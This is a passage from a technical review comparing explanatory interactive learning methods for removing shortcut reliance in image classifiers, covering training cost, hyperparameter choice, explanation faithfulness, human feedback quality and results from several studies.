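*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports a result of similar scale. In its data, every image had squares in all four corners. Feedback on 189 images, about 0.4% of the training set, raised accuracy from 72.5% to within 1.7 points of the 98.7% reached without squares. Both results depend on precise masks for a confounder of fixed size. A more variable confounder would probably require more corrections.

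### Correcting a model that already uses the shortcut

People often discover a shortcut only after training, and retraining from scratch may be too expensive. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained models normally for 50 passes through the data, until the models relied heavily on the squares, and then switched on each correction.

They report that all the methods except CDEP and RBR recovered the lost accuracy. With RRR, accuracy dropped sharply and then climbed again, which they attribute to insufficient tuning. They suspect the same problem with RBR. When a correction begins late, the prediction error is already tiny and the explanation error can be huge, so the first weight updates can ruin the model. They remedy such imbalances by capping the explanation error.

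### Training time and memory

Fifty passes through DecoyMNIST took 96 seconds without correction. CE took 178 seconds because it doubled the training data. HINT and RRR-G each took just under 300 seconds, CDEP took 451 and RRR took 492. RBR, which uses second derivatives, took 1,009 seconds, and on DecoyFMNIST it was nearly 13 times slower than ordinary training. Friedrich and colleagues consider RBR infeasible for larger image datasets.

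They also found that CDEP demanded the most from the graphics processor. Rieger and colleagues, by contrast, claim that CDEP needs only slightly more memory than ordinary training. They found CDEP's efficiency advantage clearest when they froze a network's early layers and trained only the later ones, so the difference may partly reflect how each team trained its networks.

### Choosing λ without a clean test set

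Friedrich and colleagues tried λ values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and chose among them by test accuracy on the decoy data. RRR worked across the widest range of values. RBR, HINT and CDEP sometimes failed to train. The value chosen for CDEP was the highest tried, so a larger λ might have improved its results.

Choosing a setting and reporting its performance on the same test images tends to make results look slightly too good. Lacking a clean test set is a bigger problem, because a shortcut raises accuracy on images that still contain the confounder. On DecoyFMNIST, for example, the unrevised model scored 99.5% on its training images and the RRR-G model scored 90.2%. Anyone choosing between them by those scores would keep the unrevised model, although it is 20 points worse on the clean test set.

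This difficulty extends beyond XIL. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) notes that several methods designed to work without confounder labels still need a validation set that has those labels, or is balanced between the groups, to choose their settings. A very small clean set may not be enough. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a case with only two validation images from the rare group. A wide search over settings could pick a poor model that happened to get both right.

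The accuracies on the decoy data are therefore best read as what each method can achieve with good settings. A practitioner would need some other way to find those settings, so RRR's tolerance of different values is an advantage.

### Is there "no free lunch"?

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that changing a module is "no free lunch": improving one criterion does not guarantee improving the others. RRR, RRR-G and RBR allow a fairly direct test because they use the same kind of penalty with different explainers. Replacing RRR's input gradients with Grad-CAM (RRR-G) reduced the training time on DecoyMNIST from 492 to 291 seconds and the Grad-CAM score from 13.3% to 1.5%. But it also lowered accuracy on DecoyFMNIST by 10.8 points and made the method more sensitive to incomplete masks. Using influence functions instead (RBR) gave the best accuracy on DecoyMNIST, but doubled RRR's training time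 and made the method fragile.

The hypothesis holds in this sense, but it is a weak claim, since a single trade-off is enough to confirm it. It also suggests that the methods were more evenly matched than they were on the decoy data. RRR was within 0.3 points of the best accuracy on both datasets, needed few corrections, worked fairly well with half masks and recovered models that already used the shortcut. Its main drawbacks were a fivefold increase in training time and that Grad-CAM and LIME maps still showed attention to the squares. It would be a sensible first choice for a small, clearly separate confounder.

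Combining methods also involves trade-offs. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting trained models with RRR and HINT together, so that the feedback covered both wrong and right reasons. On DecoyMNIST, the combination had a Grad-CAM score of 5.3%, lower than either method alone, but its accuracy was also lower, at 94.4% compared with 98.8% for RRR and 96.6% for HINT. On DecoyFMNIST, its accuracy was 89.4%, the same as RRR alone.

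## Does correcting a model's explanations change what it relies on?

The aim of XIL is a model that is right for the right reasons. Correcting explanations can achieve this only if three claims are true:

1. The explanation shows what the model uses.
2. The person can tell right reasons from wrong ones.
3. Changing the explanation changes what the model uses.

In 2020 Schramowski and colleagues wrote that XIL assumes both the model's explanations and the person's feedback are faithful. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model relies on. They called the faithfulness of explanations an active research question and added that even scientific experts do not always know the reasons for a prediction.

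Correcting a model's explanations may not change what the model relies on, and Schramowski and colleagues did not list the claim that it does. The claim would follow if explanations always stayed faithful to the model, but an explainer that works on an ordinary model may stop working once training has optimised the explanations it produces. A map could then stop highlighting the source tag on a horse picture while the model still uses the tag. Such a map would be merely plausible, meaning that it agrees with what people expect.

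### Explainers that contradict each other

Friedrich and colleagues say they assume the explainers are correct, but they also report evidence against this. They inspected 200 maps for each combination of correction method and explainer, and found that input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME differed markedly and sometimes gave opposite pictures of the same model. The unrevised DecoyMNIST model's low test accuracy shows that it used the grey squares, but in one example its Grad-CAM map does not highlight the square, so a person who saw only that map would have found nothing to correct.

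We would expect some disagreement, because input gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to pixels, whereas LIME removes whole parts of the image. A network's output might stay the same when a square's shade changes slightly but change when the square is removed. Both maps would then be accurate, but neither would fully show what the network uses.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude from the wrong reason scores that the effect of XIL extends beyond the explainer used in training, but they also conclude that XIL works reliably only on that explainer, which is hard to reconcile with the first conclusion.

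In the follow-up *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich and colleagues penalised several explainers at once. On DecoyMNIST, adding the RRR-G penalty to RRR cut the Grad-CAM score from 13.3% to 3.1%. RRR-G alone gave a slightly lower Grad-CAM score, but the combination also brought the input gradient score to zero.

LIME is a better test because none of these penalties uses it. It still marked 32.1% of the square as important with RRR, 29.6% with the two penalties together and 27.9% when RBR was added as a third. Yet the model with two penalties classified 98.1% of the test images correctly, even though the shades in those images were random. A model that relied heavily on the shades could not do that, so part of the LIME score may reflect a weakness of LIME rather than of the model.

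### Gradients at a single point

Input gradients have a more specific weakness, which Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) try to fix in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. A gradient describes only how the output responds to tiny changes in one image. Suppose a network's output changes in steps as a decoy square gets darker. Between steps the gradient is zero, so RRR adds no penalty, even though a slightly darker square could still change the answer.

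Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient over the marked pixels that can be found by changing only those pixels, within a set distance ε of the original image. If that gradient is at most δ, changing the marked pixels by up to ε changes the output by at most δ × ε. Keeping this penalty small therefore limits the model's behaviour as well as its explanation.

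Computing the exact maximum is infeasible for complex networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. They sample nearby images at random, search step by step for one with a large gradient, or calculate an upper limit on the gradient. Sampling and searching can miss the worst case, so only the upper limit gives a guarantee.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, which is accuracy on whichever group of images a model handles worst.

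| Training | DecoyMNIST | Plant images | Skin cancer images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 22.4 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| RRR | 85.4 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| R4, sampling | 88.9 | 66.5 | 78.2 |
| R4, search | 89.5 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| R4, upper limit | 94.7 | 82.3 | 71.5 |

R4 did better than RRR in every case, although some results varied widely between runs. On the plant images, the standard deviation was 20.6 points for RRR and 29.2 for the sampling version. Ghitu and colleagues also tried RRR with gradients averaged over noisy copies of each image. This scored 85.3% on DecoyMNIST, no better than ordinary RRR, so R4's advantage came from controlling the gradient around the image, not just from a smoother explainer. The version with the upper limit helped most on two of the three datasets, but Ghitu and colleagues give no results for it on the larger networks they tested.

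### Penalty or reward?

The next claim is that people can tell right reasons from wrong ones. Friedrich and colleagues expect wrong reasons to be easier to name than right ones, but concede that penalising one wrong reason may only move the model to another.

Tao and Shokri (2025) argue instead, in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, that pointing out the right reason is much easier than listing every mistake a model might make. When a confounder is already known, they recommend removing it and training on clean data rather than penalising the model for using it.

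Their own method alternates between two stages. In the first, the network trains on labels as usual. In the second, it processes a copy of the image that shows only the region a person marked as the right reason. An added layer then learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the copy.

Tao and Shokri tested their method on small datasets, including simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. To check which rule the networks had learned, they removed the bodies and tested whether the networks could tell triangles from circles. After training on 100 drawings, networks trained on labels alone scored 62.3%, networks with a gradient penalty 60.6% and networks trained with the new method 81.3%. With 1,000 drawings the scores were closer, at 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6% respectively. This is better evidence than an explanation map because it measures what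 the networks do. However, the tests cover only tasks with two classes, and Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot force a model to use only the right reasons.

They also cite the 2023 comparison as confirming that earlier methods often do no better than training on labels alone. That is true of the skin cancer images but not of most results on the decoy data.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because they concern different tasks. In the XIL loop, a person only has to recognise that something in a map is wrong. Tao and Shokri's annotators explain the labels before training, when nobody knows which mistakes the model will make. The difficulty also depends on the subject. A birdwatcher can mark the beak that distinguishes two species, but Schramowski and colleagues note that even an expert cannot be certain what a valid explanation looks like for a leaf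 in the early stages of disease.

Removing the confounder is sensible when it is a tag or a patch with clear edges, but harder when it appears in every image, as the gel did in the sugar beet experiment.

### The dark corners

On the skin cancer images, a penalty may have moved a model from one wrong reason to another. Friedrich and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps for a photograph with a red patch. After correction with RRR, the map highlights the dark corners of the photograph, a confounder the researchers had not known about. With HINT, the map focuses more on the lesion.

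They count this as a strength of XIL because correcting one confounder helped them discover another. In an interactive setting, a person could then mark the corners and retrain the model. But the case also shows why a low wrong reason score for the patches does not prove that the model uses the right reasons. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of R4, which is that when several shortcuts are present, suppressing some can make a model rely more on others.

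The comparison between the two maps is less convincing. HINT trains the model to produce good Grad-CAM maps, the kind shown in the figure, whereas RRR trains it on explanations from a different method. We should therefore expect HINT's map to look better even if both models relied on the same things. On images without patches, the HINT model was slightly less accurate than the RRR model. Friedrich and colleagues left the skin images out of their further experiments because they might contain other confounders. They did not test whether covering the corners changes the diagnosis, so the map is the only evidence that the model uses the corners.

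### How good is people's feedback?

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, the study of order effects mentioned earlier, collected feedback from 713 people in two experiments instead of using program-generated masks. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed which region had led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes.

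In the first experiment, 60% of the classifier's boxes were correct overall. The share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. The order had its clearest effect on difficult images where the classifier's box was wrong. On these, people who had seen many errors early agreed with the classifier slightly less (their boxes had an overlap of 0.19 with the classifier's, compared with 0.24 in the other groups). In the second experiment, participants believed the classifier had been updated between two sessions, and the order of the sessions did not affect how much they agreed with it.

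The quality of the feedback matters more for XIL. Participants' boxes covered 75% to 78% of the true face area on average, but only 69% when the classifier's box was wrong, so feedback was less accurate in the cases that needed correction. On difficult images in the first experiment, they covered 62%.

Participants could move the boxes but not resize them, so their errors were in where they placed them. Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 with several kinds of faulty mask and found that shrinking the mask had little effect, while shifting it made the results worse. Enlarging it harmed the results most, because the mask then also covered relevant features. The 2023 test with half masks may therefore have made the methods look better than they would with real feedback.

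The participants' task was also easier than judging a model's reasons, because they already knew that a face detector should look at the face and only had to locate it. The experiments do not test whether people would recognise an unexpected confounder, and no model was trained on the participants' corrections.

### Better maps without better answers

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, applied XIL to a task whose confounders are less clearly defined than grey squares. They selected 1,830 photographs, each showing one person labelled as male or female. In place of human feedback, they used the person's outline and treated everything outside it as irrelevant. They tested CAIPI, RRR and a combination of the two in 22 settings.

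In 18 of the 22 settings, the maps overlapped more with the person than the unrevised model's maps did. Accuracy exceeded the unrevised model's 74.6% in only two settings. The better of these reached 75.4%, or about two more correct answers on the 257 test images. The setting with the best overlap, a CAIPI version, raised the overlap score from 0.316 to 0.502, but its accuracy was only 66.1%. As with the horse pictures in the 2020 study, the lower accuracy could mean either that the model had lost a shortcut that still worked on the test images or that the correction had damaged the model.

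Satriani and colleagues also report that XIL balanced the errors between men and women. The unrevised model's errors were split 46% to 54%. In the most balanced setting the split was 51% to 49%, but the maps overlapped less with the person than before any correction. These differences involve only a few photographs. The researchers also point out that the masks include clothing, so a model could rely on stereotypes about clothes while its maps still fell within the person's outline.

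### Measuring behaviour separately

To test whether changing a model's explanations changes what it relies on, researchers have to measure the two separately. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, did so using pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background matched to the clothing class, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test set it agreed only by chance.

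They trained two kinds of network with four objectives, separately and together. Three of the objectives closely resemble methods in the 2023 comparison, though none of the four is identical to one.

| Objective | What training encourages | Closest 2023 method |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Correct answers when only the object is visible | CE |
| Uncertainty | No confident answer when the object is covered | None |
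| Invariance | No attribution outside the object | RRR |
| Alignment | A map that matches the object's outline | HINT |

Invariance and Alignment act on the model's explanations. They had the clearest effect on plausibility, raising the share of attribution inside the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency, which changes the training images instead, improved the attribution maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average.

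Dembinsky and colleagues then tested reliance directly by showing the networks the object alone and the shortcut alone. A successful correction should raise accuracy on the object and lower it on the shortcut. Sufficiency did this most reliably for corner squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label. It worked less well for the colour tint because the tint also covers the object, so hiding the background does not remove it. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

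The improvement in the maps also depended on the explainer. Training used input gradients, and the gains carried over well to related explainers but less well to LIME and others that alter or remove parts of the image. This result, from different data and larger networks, matches the pattern in the 2023 scores.

Their last measure was faithfulness, which they tested by altering pixels from most to least important according to the map, then in reverse. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change sooner when the most important pixels are altered first. Faithfulness did not move with the other measures. For one network trained with all four objectives on strongly predictive corner squares, accuracy rose, reliance shifted to the object and the maps became more plausible, yet faithfulness fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanation moved further towards the object than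 the model's behaviour did. The unrevised model's maps could be more faithful because they highlighted the shortcut it was using.

This study is the most direct evidence here that a better map does not prove a better model. The researchers compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it. They also say their results are not a general argument against training with explanations, which can help when the marked regions are well grounded in the causes of the label.

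### Why RRR could still gain 31 points

RRR raised accuracy on DecoyFMNIST by 31 points in the 2023 comparison, about twenty times the best average gain from Invariance or Alignment. Both results can be right because the experiments differ in several ways.

One difference is that Friedrich and colleagues' mask covered only the small grey square, so the whole penalty fell on the confounder, while Dembinsky and colleagues' mask covered everything outside the object. In the images with a corner square, most of that area was harmless background.

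Another difference is that RRR penalises the raw gradient, whereas Invariance and Alignment use maps rescaled so that only each region's share counts. Suppose the gradient is 2 on the corner square and 2 on the object, so the square's share is 50%. If the gradient on the object rises to 6, the square's share falls to 25%, although the model is as sensitive to the square as before and RRR's penalty on it would stay the same. A rescaled map can therefore improve without the model relying less on the shortcut. RRR-G, which also uses rescaled maps, recovered less accuracy than RRR on DecoyFMNIST, as expected if rescaling makes the penalty less effective, though RRR-G also uses a different explainer.

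Finally, there was less accuracy to recover in Dembinsky and colleagues' study. In the 2023 data, the shade of the square always matched the label during training. Dembinsky and colleagues included much weaker shortcuts, for which they found only small gains, and colour tints that no mask can isolate. An average over such different cases doesn't show how well a method works on the easiest ones.

Even a large gain in accuracy may not come from the feedback. Ghitu and colleagues found that methods using weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, had almost the same worst-group accuracy however many masks they received. They suspect that weight decay produced much of the improvement in earlier studies. But most of RRR's gain on DecoyMNIST did depend on marking the right pixels, as the 2023 checks with arbitrary and empty masks showed. Empty masks raised accuracy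 by only 1.0 point.
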